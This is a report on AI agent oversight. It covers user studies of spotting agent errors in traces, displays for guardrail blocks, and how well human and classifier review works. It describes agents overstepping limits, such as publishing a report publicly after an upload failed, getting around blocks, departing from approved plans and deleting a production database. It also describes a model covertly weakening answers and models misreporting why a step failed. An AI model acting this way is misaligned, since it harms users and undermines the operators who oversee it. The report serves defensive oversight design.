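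A shortlist of steps is more defensible on an operator's screen than a label such as "caused by: change agent", which these results don't justify. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast's first choice was right 36% of the time, but its top five included the right step 78% of the time. An operator could start reading at those five steps.

### Errors missed with the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors themselves. Its three studies each had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent's interface shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

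Participants in the opening study supervised three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The trace contained the agent's description of its actions, so reading it carefully did not reveal the error.

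Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many checked the agent's work only if the final answer looked odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

The researchers then tried three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
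- The specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family lived outside Washington State.

Each participant used all three displays and judged three finished answers with each, two wrong and one right. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
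|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart probably contributed to this, because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not the mistakes within them. For example, visiting the aquarium's website and adding up the prices is a good plan, but the total may be wrong if one of the prices is a guess.

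The percentages make the ranking look much more certain than it is. They correspond to 9, 12 and 15 detections out of 23, so six judgements separate the best display from the worst. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between those two displays would be roughly −2 to 54 percentage points. Each person made several judgements, so the interval should be wider.

The study also used different tasks for each display, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. People spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often when using it (eight times, against four with the flowchart and two with the citations). Some of the specification's advantage may come from that extra reading.

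### Faster, but no better at catching errors

For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant words and screenshots in the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

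They report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread between results:

g = J × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

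| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The new display helped participants find errors sooner, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Both extra correct judgements therefore came from right answers that they no longer rejected.

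Participants' confidence became less informative with the new display. With the original display, their average confidence was 3.6 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.0 when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so participants who had missed an error were about as confident as those who had correctly found none.

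The ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

These results are all tentative because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for the effect on time includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes it. Some participants gave more than one of the judgements used for the second interval, and the researchers calculated many effects, so one could look notable by chance. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. They could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

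### Looking things up in a long run

Two other studies found clear improvements in accuracy as well as speed. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows an agent's activity, use of time, files and terminal commands in separate views. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the comparison mainly tests how that information was arranged. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about which files an agent had produced (74 seconds) and how long it had spent on each activity (59 seconds).

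*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram. Longer actions have larger symbols, and failed ones appear in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real coding sessions, half with VibeTrace and half with ordinary logs.

| Study | People | What they had to decide | Older display | Newer display |
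|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | 12 | Whether the agent's answer was right | 73% correct, 233 seconds | 77% correct, 221 seconds |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | What the agent had done | 80% correct, 145 seconds | 93% correct, 90 seconds |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | What had happened, where an error was, and why | 76% correct, 99.7 seconds | 95% correct, 44.0 seconds |

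The difference in accuracy probably comes from the task. People asked "Which step failed?" already know that there is a failure to search for. An operator who returns to a finished run has to decide whether anything is wrong. Good organisation makes recorded facts easier to find, but it doesn't reveal that a plausible price was a guess.

Both teams also wrote the questions used to test their own tool, which may have favoured it. In the AgentGUI study, part of the gain in accuracy comes from one person who scored 50% with the older dashboard.

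A VibeTrace diagram helped one user find out why an agent had failed to write a web page. The agent had investigated two designs for a chat application but never produced the page the user wanted. The diagram showed three actions in red, and the user opened each one. The first had hit a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two had failed because the agent had no access to the tool for writing files. The colour showed the user where to look, but the user had to read the details to learn which errors had prevented the agent from writing the page.

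### Does more detail mean more oversight?

Showing more of what an agent does helps an operator catch an error only if the trace contains a sign of the error and the operator both reads that part and recognises the error there. A more detailed trace is more likely to contain the sign, but it can also make the operator less likely to read it.

A fuller trace can lead an operator to catch fewer errors. Suppose it raises the chance that the trace contains a sign of the error from 60% to 90%, but lowers the chance that the operator reads the relevant part from 50% to 25%. If the operator recognises 80% of the errors they read, the detection rate falls from 24% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8) to 18% (0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants did skip some of the screenshots when there were several for one fact. In the last study, many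 checked the agent's arithmetic, where a right answer was easy to recognise, and missed errors elsewhere.

People may not realise when detail isn't helping them. Participants in the second study ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last of the displays for general preference but first for checking an answer. They could be right that it is best for checking, because the study didn't measure how many errors they would have caught with the full trace alone. But the full trace had not prevented the errors in the aquarium task.

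Showing operators only a summary is also risky, because it can leave out the one step that went wrong. People using the list of requirements often went back to the full trace to understand the list. In TraceElephant, the AI model's accuracy fell by almost half when the detail was never recorded.

Automatic attribution also seems to benefit from full records and selective reading. Luo and colleagues start from the final result and trace repeated numbers and names back through the messages agents passed to each other. A model then reads the steps linked this way in detail and the rest in outline. In four comparisons, this method used 66–90% less text than the most accurate competing method and was slightly more accurate. The case for full detail therefore applies to the log, which should keep everything, but not to the first screen an operator sees.

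### An overview that opens into the log

Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for an overview from which they could open the details, which designers call drill-down. VibeTrace users worked similarly. They usually began with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and then opened individual steps. Yan and colleagues call this selective oversight, and conclude that people want answers to particular questions more than they want the whole history.

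The participants also had specific requests for the overview. They wanted it to make unverified requirements stand out, put the most important assumptions first and link directly to the original source. They wanted to know when the agent had looked for something without finding it. An overview of the payment incident could look like this:

| Item | State | Details it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: payments are back to normal speed | Unknown, no reading since 14:07 | Response times from 14:02 |
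| Requirement: traffic has moved off the slow servers | Not met | Blocked call at 14:05 |
| Assumption: the slow servers are the cause | Not checked | Diagnosis agent's readings and message |
| Assumption: a restart won't interrupt payments | Not checked | Restart call, with its arguments |

The operator should set the requirements before the run, so that the agent can't choose standards it has already met. The overview should show whether each requirement has been met based on checks of the system, unlike the green ticks in the last Microsoft study. None of these studies tested an overview built this way, so it's unclear whether it would help people catch more errors. Listing the assumptions is harder to automate, because an agent or a second model would probably have to do it, and either could leave out an important one.

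An overview of requirements can show steps the agents missed, while even a perfect list of tool calls contains only what they did. Several participants worried about sources that the agent had never consulted, which the log could not show. In the payment incident, the most important call is the reading that neither agent took after the restart. The operator can see that it is missing only because a requirement that depends on it is still unmet.

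## Showing guardrail decisions and blocked actions

A list of tool calls can show the operator of the payment service that the traffic shift didn't go through. To decide how to respond, the operator also needs to know which check stopped the shift, why, and what the agent did afterwards. The surrounding software can keep this information in a guardrail decision record, with one entry for each action that a check examined.

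| Field | Entry for the traffic shift | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Move Group A's traffic to Group B | Tool call |
| Check | Change-freeze check | Guardrail |
| Decided by | Fixed rule | Guardrail |
| Verdict | Blocked at 14:05 | Guardrail |
| Reason | No changes to live systems during the freeze | Guardrail |
| Left undone | Traffic not moved; payment speed unknown | Log and later readings |
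| Agent's next action | Requested a restart of Group A at 14:07 | Log |

The last row shows a problem that the operator could otherwise miss. A restart also changes a live system, so the freeze should have stopped it too, unless the organisation exempts restarts. Perhaps nobody attached the check to the restart tool.

The "decided by" field matters because a fixed rule, a classifier and a person can each be wrong in different ways. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so repeating the request is pointless. A classifier, a model that assesses whether an action is safe, may give a different result given more context. A person may know something that isn't in the log.

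The record should also show whether the operator can lift the block. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes some blocks that no user request can override and others that the user can lift by asking for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

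Some guardrails have more than two verdicts. Yang's AgentTrust, which also rates risk, can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. Its explanation must list the rules that the action triggered. For some blocked commands, it also suggests a safer version, such as one that lets only a file's owner, rather than everyone, change the file.

### Five events behind "I couldn't do that"

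An agent that writes "I couldn't restart the servers" may be describing any of five events, and each needs a different response.

| Event | What the records show | Operator's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by a guardrail | A guardrail decision against this call | If the block is right, wait or choose a permitted action; if it is wrong, correct the rule or supply the missing context |
| Denied by access rights | A permission error from the target system | Ask the system's owner for access, or give the step to someone who has it |
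| Rejected by a person | An approver's refusal | Ask the approver what would have to change |
| Declined by the model | A refusal in the agent's message, with no tool call | Clarify the request, or do the step by hand |
| Failed technically | An error or a timeout | Check whether the change took effect, then retry if that is safe |

If an operator mistakes a timeout for an access problem and gives the agent wider access, the timeout isn't fixed and the agent's next mistake can do more damage. The operator can't determine the cause from the agent's explanation alone, because models sometimes blame a tool failure on a policy that doesn't exist.

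Access rights and guardrails are easy to confuse because both enforce rules. Access rights belong to an account and apply whatever the reason for an action, while a guardrail assesses a particular action. Error codes don't always distinguish them. In Anthropic's *Error reference*, the code 403, which means a server has refused a request, can come from a login problem or a network policy that blocks the destination. Logging in again fixes only the login problem. The network policy's response also includes the reason "host_not_allowed", so the screen should show that reason beside the code.

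When a person rejects a call, the agent may not receive the reason. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, the software skips the rejected call, sends the model a rejection message and resumes the run. The application can pass on the approver's own message, but otherwise the model receives a standard one. The standard message doesn't show whether the approver objected to restarting the servers at all or only to restarting all eight at once.

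The toolkit also lets an approver reject a tool for the rest of the run. Later calls to that tool fail without human review, so the record should mark them as covered by an earlier rejection.

The word "refusal" is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers can stop requests to several Claude models, and that the response then gives "refusal" as the reason it ended. Because a check separate from the model made that decision, the event belongs with guardrail blocks. Rewording the request may not help, because the classifiers on the Claude Fable models also examine files, search results and other material the model reads.

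A check can fail for technical reasons. If Claude Code's classifier is overloaded, the software holds the action back and displays a message that it can't determine whether the action is safe. Anthropic advises waiting briefly and trying again. The action hasn't been found unsafe, so the operator has no reason to look for a safer alternative. The record should give the verdict as "none" and the cause as a failed check.

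### What current tools do after a block

Agent software can halt the run, pause it or let the agent continue.

| Tool | What happens to the run | When a person becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's toolkit, guardrail | Halts | When the application reports the halt |
| OpenAI's toolkit, approval | Pauses, and can resume later | Before the action runs |
| Codex with Auto-review | Continues with a safer action, or stops to ask | When the agent asks, or after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
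| Claude Code in auto mode | Continues | When the agent asks, or after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses the term "tripwire" for a guardrail result that halts the run. The application receives the halt as an error, and its developer decides what the operator sees. If the developer handles it like any other error, the operator will see a technical failure. If the guardrail runs alongside the agent to save time, the agent may have made tool calls before the halt, and the screen should list them.

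An approval request pauses the run and saves its state, so the same run can continue once someone answers. The wait may be long, and a restart that made sense at 14:07 could be harmful the next morning, so the approval prompt should show when the agent proposed the action and how old its evidence is. Requests from subagents appear on the main run, so the operator doesn't have to search for them.

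The toolkit's guardrails don't cover every step. Input guardrails check only the first agent in a chain, output guardrails check only the agent that writes the final answer, and tool guardrails check only the tools that developers attach them to. In the payment run, an input guardrail would check the request to the diagnosis agent but not the instructions that the change agent received. A screen should therefore distinguish "allowed" from "no check ran". If both are shown as a call without a warning, the operator may assume that a guardrail approved the restart.

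Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send actions that need approval to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer denies an action, the working agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a materially safer action or ask the user. Codex reports review timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

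The user can then approve one denied action from a list of up to ten. The approval covers a single retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is a good design for an operator in a hurry, because approving one restart doesn't also approve later ones.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. A classifier reviews riskier actions, and the agent usually looks for another route after a block. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total keeps growing until it reaches twenty and manual approval returns. A session could therefore collect nineteen scattered blocks before the operator sees a prompt, so the operator's screen should show the running total. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. Prompts also help only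 if people read them, and in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command.

An unattended run has no operator to prompt. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a run ending once it reaches the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and keeps working. This can save a night's work, but the operator may find in the morning that the finished run is missing several steps.

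Claude Code's display of a block is incomplete in several places:

- The notice near the input box names the tool and the reason but leaves out the command.
- The "Recently denied" list identifies a shell command by the agent's own description of it.
- The conversation may fold a blocked call into a line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", although the blocked command didn't run.
- When the classifier's answer is unreadable, or another safety check refuses the classifier's request, the action appears in neither the notice nor the list.

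Other software can still get the exact information. In auto mode, Claude Code sends an event containing the original command for each denial, including denials without a verdict. An organisation that builds its own operator screen can fill in the record from these events without relying on the agent's description.

### A failed upload and a blocked alternative

An incident inside Anthropic shows why an operator needs to see related events together. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do next.

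An operator who saw only one of these events could easily respond badly.

| Event | Type | Likely response to this event alone |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the internal drive | Failed technically | Let the agent keep trying |
| Publication on a public site | Blocked by a guardrail | Request an exemption, or dismiss the matter as solved |
| Question to the user | Waiting for an answer | Suggest another place to put the report |

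Together, the events show that the agent chose a dangerous place to put the report when it couldn't upload it to the drive. The sensible response is to repair the upload and keep the block. If the organisation only counts the block as a success for its guardrail, the drive may stay broken and the next agent may make the same attempt.

"I couldn't share the report" would be a true account of both the failure and the block. The screen should instead show a chain:

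- Goal: put the report on the internal drive (not met)
  - Upload to the internal drive: failed
  - Publish on a public site: blocked
  - Ask the user for the next step: waiting

Software can't build this chain from the order of the log alone, because an agent may be working on several jobs at once. Both calls involved the same report, which is a good basis for linking them, as is the operator's original requirement. If only the agent's explanation connects two events, the screen should label the connection as the agent's account.

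Anthropic chose this example to support making auto mode the default, and doesn't say why the upload failed or what the user decided. The example is evidence that this sequence can happen, but not of how often.

### When a safe detour meets the goal

Many blocks don't need an operator's attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied seven. The working agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

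The operator should get a prompt for those three. Alerts for the other four would mostly add noise, but the tool should still record those blocks because the agent's workaround can produce a different result from the one requested. For example, an agent that can't put a report on a shared drive might send it to two colleagues, which is harmless but leaves the rest of the team without the report.

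An agent can also work around a block in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a guardrail stops an agent from deleting old payment records to free disk space. The agent could instead move the records to an approved archive, which keeps them, or delete them with another tool, which causes the loss that the guardrail was meant to prevent. Both actions free the same space, so both would appear successful if the operator checked only the disk.

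The screen should show the blocked action and its replacement side by side, with the changes each would make. It should use a label such as "goal met by another route" only if a reading confirms that the goal was met and the replacement passed its own check.

### When the block is wrong

In Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. Anthropic considers this tolerable because a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once.

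Small rates add up over a run. If each of *n* harmless actions has a 0.4% chance of a wrong block, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.996ⁿ

The figure is about 21% for 59 tool calls, the median number per session in the SWE-chat collection. Assuming independence probably makes wrong blocks look more evenly spread than they are. Anthropic notes that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context about it, so some organisations may see many more wrong blocks than others.

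The same formula can be used to check claims about how well a guardrail works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if each session had 26 tool calls, wrong blocks alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions at the earlier error rate. The classifier has changed since then, and many of Gusto's blocks may have been right. Nobody can tell from the 10% figure how many were, so an organisation should have someone review a sample of its blocks.

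Having to retry after a wrongly blocked action does little harm when the agent is tidying code, but it may do more during an incident. Claude Code blocks production deployments by default, and a general request doesn't count as permission. If the operator only told the agent to "fix the slow payments", Claude Code could therefore block a rollback that the operator would gladly have approved. Losses from the slow payments would keep growing while the agent looked for alternatives.

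During an incident, the screen should rank blocked actions by the harm from leaving them undone, and show who can lift each block. The operator also needs to see the exact command, because a block can be right even when the action is urgent. If the block is wrong, a single approved retry deals with the emergency, and someone can correct the rule afterwards. A broad exception written during the incident would leave the service less protected after it ended.

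### An answer from a weaker model

Some guardrails let the request through but weaken the answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Claude Fable 5 did this at its release in June 2026. When the model detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it deliberately gave a less effective answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page document about the model and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers criticised the practice, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

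An operator couldn't have found this in an ordinary log. The request succeeded, an answer arrived, and no tool call was missing. Someone who received a weak answer might have blamed their own instructions or acted on it as the model's best work. The small share of traffic offers limited comfort, because anyone working in the affected field had reason to doubt every answer. **Only the party that weakens an answer can reliably record that it did so.**

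Openly switching to another model is easier to show. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice of the switch and a label on each answer naming the model that wrote it. Users can choose to pause the conversation instead. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, sending suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* shows that the switching began when some versions of the product could not yet display a notice.

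Software built on Anthropic's models can miss a switch to another model even when Anthropic marks it. The response in which the switch happens contains a marker naming both models. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the conversation may go straight to the replacement, and those responses don't contain the marker. A screen that relies only on the marker would show one brief substitution while the weaker model continued the job. The software should instead read the model's name from every response.

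When a guardrail switches a request to another model, the decision record should give the verdict as "substituted" and list the requested model, the model that answered and the reason for the switch. The screen should also remove any confidence figure based on the original model's past work, because nobody has tested that figure on the replacement.

### A run marked complete with one blocked step

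*Permission Modes*, a third-party tutorial on Claude Code, shows the output of a run in which the agent tried to write one file. The software blocked the write because the file was outside the project's directory. The output marks the result "success" with no error and records the blocked write in a separate list of denials.

The agent accurately reported that it lacked permission, and the job changed nothing. The software's own label was misleading because, like MCP's "completed", it meant only that the run had ended.

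Companies also differ in how they report a block on a whole request. Anthropic returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response. OpenAI returns an error with the code "cyber_policy" when it has temporarily withdrawn access to certain models because of suspicious activity. A dashboard that counted errors would record the OpenAI case as a failure and the Anthropic case as a success, although neither operator got the work they asked for.

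The screen should use the result field only to confirm that the run has ended. It can then compare the list of denials with the operator's requirements. If the blocked write was the whole job, the headline should be "Not done: file write blocked". If the agent finished four required changes and the guardrail blocked an optional one, "Required work complete; one optional step blocked" is accurate. The screen should not colour the whole run red just because one step was blocked, since operators would learn to ignore red runs if nothing important was missing from them.

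### How much of the reason to show

In most sessions, Claude Code now shows "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for every action that its classifier judges unsafe. Anthropic explains that the classifier scores an action's severity and doesn't write an explanation. An operator can see that a classifier blocked the action, but not whether the problem was the destination, the data or the lack of a clear request.

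A fuller reason makes it easier to recognise a wrong block and choose the right correction, and it may also help the agent. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex, which receives a reason, reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. But Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, even though most sessions give it only the fixed phrase. Neither company compared full reasons with short ones, so the benefit to agents is uncertain.

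There are also good reasons to withhold some detail. A precise account of what triggered a check could help someone get past it, and the agent may read it too. The reason can also expose sensitive material. If a guardrail stops an agent from sending out a password, the password shouldn't appear on the operator's screen. A model's explanation may also not give the true cause of its verdict. Anthropic recommends treating the explanations that some sessions still provide as a hint.

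The screen can give operators most of what they need without revealing how the check works. It can show the exact action with any secrets masked, the general category of the problem, the work left undone and the person who can review the block. Security staff can see the detailed scores and matching rules in a restricted log. Anthropic's refusal messages partly follow this pattern by giving a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. Both fields can be permanently empty, and the screen should then display "no reason given", because a blank space looks like a page that is still loading.

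## Whether operators notice what the screen shows

As with an agent's trace, any screen helps an operator only if it shows the relevant fact and the operator notices and understands it. Preventing harm adds a fourth step, which is having time to act. With each probability depending on the steps before it, the argument is

P(harm stopped) = P(shown) × P(noticed) × P(understood) × P(in time)

If each step had a 90% chance, the operator would stop only about 66% of harmful actions.

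Accurate status labels and complete logs mainly improve the first step, which can fail even in a professional control room. On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes, including a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that lacked an overview of the process.

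### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested the second step in an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

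The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while Claude Code's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the two can be calculated from Anthropic's published counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), which is only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. **People reviewing the same prompts were therefore a poor backup for the automatic check.**

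The first step succeeded in all 1,053 cases because the command was in the prompt. The experiment can't fully distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and saw no danger. But people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that their attention faded. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

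Anthropic was studying its own product, and it announced in the same article that auto mode would become the default. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read a prompt than someone responsible for live payments. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual.

The 89% figure has limits too. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands it was meant to block were also obviously dangerous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of an earlier version on ambiguous tasks, where the agent could easily do more than the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that went too far (19%) and 22 of 111 acceptable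 ones (20%), so a block in that test was no evidence that an action had gone too far.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice would cover the restart in the payment incident, but the experiment gives little reason to think another routine prompt would be enough.

### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a low refusal rate can't establish that by itself, because most prompts concern safe commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would refuse only 1% of prompts.

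The figure for plans shows that the same product can prompt users to disagree with it. A plan usually comes before the work, when the user is thinking about the goal, and it covers many actions at once. But a plan also gives users more to object to, and they may reject a sound one because they prefer another approach. Nobody has reported how many bad plans users accept. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent often departs from it.

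By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A better permission prompt would make little difference in these cases because it would rarely appear.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

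### Fifty-nine alarms, nine of them real

A designer might try to restore attention by flagging dangerous actions. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The flag catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly marks 5% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

The operator sees about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them (15%) are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

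bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

where *b* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the flag catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly marks. Most of the alarms are false because dangerous actions are so rare, even though the flag makes few mistakes on any one action.

| Change to the example | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
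| None | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| The flag catches all 10 dangerous actions | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| The flag wrongly marks 1% of harmless actions | 19 | 9 | 48% |
| 100 of the 1,000 actions are dangerous | 135 | 90 | 67% |

Reducing false alarms helps the operator far more than catching the last dangerous action. The two goals often conflict, though, because a stricter alarm threshold usually means that more dangerous actions are missed.

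Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alarms, especially false ones. In experiments, people often respond to about the same share of alarms as turn out to be real. An operator who did that here, responding to a random 15% of the alarms, would catch only one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

### Alarms in control rooms and hospitals

Industrial alarms produce many false warnings because designers set thresholds low to avoid missing a critical event (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*). Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

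In one experiment, 80 students sorted pictures of products into good and faulty, helped by a system that showed a red or green cue. The cues were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the other half. The students' unaided accuracy was meant to fall between the two. Those with the better system relied on it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the system and improved their results. But students with the worse system used it when they should have ignored it, and feedback didn't correct that.

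An operator's screen could give similar feedback by showing whether each past alarm was real. The benefit may be smaller in live operations, because half the products in the experiment were faulty and the students soon had many examples of both faulty and sound ones.

The number of alarms can overwhelm operators even when many are genuine. A lightning strike upset the Milford Haven refinery several hours before the explosion. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms then came at an estimated rate of more than one every two to three seconds, and several operators failed to identify liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. Nuclear plants have the same problem, and EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) describes hundreds of alarms in the first few minutes of an upset.

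In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. found that the rate at which alarms appeared affected how well people detected targets, but the share of alarms that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) did not. They also argue that schemes to reduce alarms have disappointed because they deprive operators of information. However, they tested whether people could find the relevant alarms, not whether people go on believing a system that is usually wrong.

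Research on drivers is mixed as well. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites simulator studies in which people complied with warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

Hospital studies give more support to cutting the number of alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, includes a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default thresholds with 15 using thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

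An organisation can therefore justify removing alarms that need no action, but it should keep the underlying information available. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives a test for which alarms to keep: each should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time to carry it out. "Restart proposed during change freeze: refuse, or request an exemption" passes, but "Unusual agent activity" fails unless the operator knows what to do about it.

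### Understanding the fact in time

Operators can see the sign of an error without recognising it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants asked an agent to find every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong. In most of those, the agent never scrolled to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible.

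People also change their minds about what counts as an error. One participant noticed a mistake in the recipe list but decided it was acceptable, and others changed what they wanted as the agent worked. This is another reason for operators to set the requirements before a run. Clearer presentation alone may not be enough, since people who missed an error were more confident when they used the same researchers' redesigned display.

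The last step, acting in time, depends on whether the action waits for the operator. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents work quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through several processes. The coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds left someone watching a live trace no useful time to intervene. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have disrupted training on hundreds of processors, but auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

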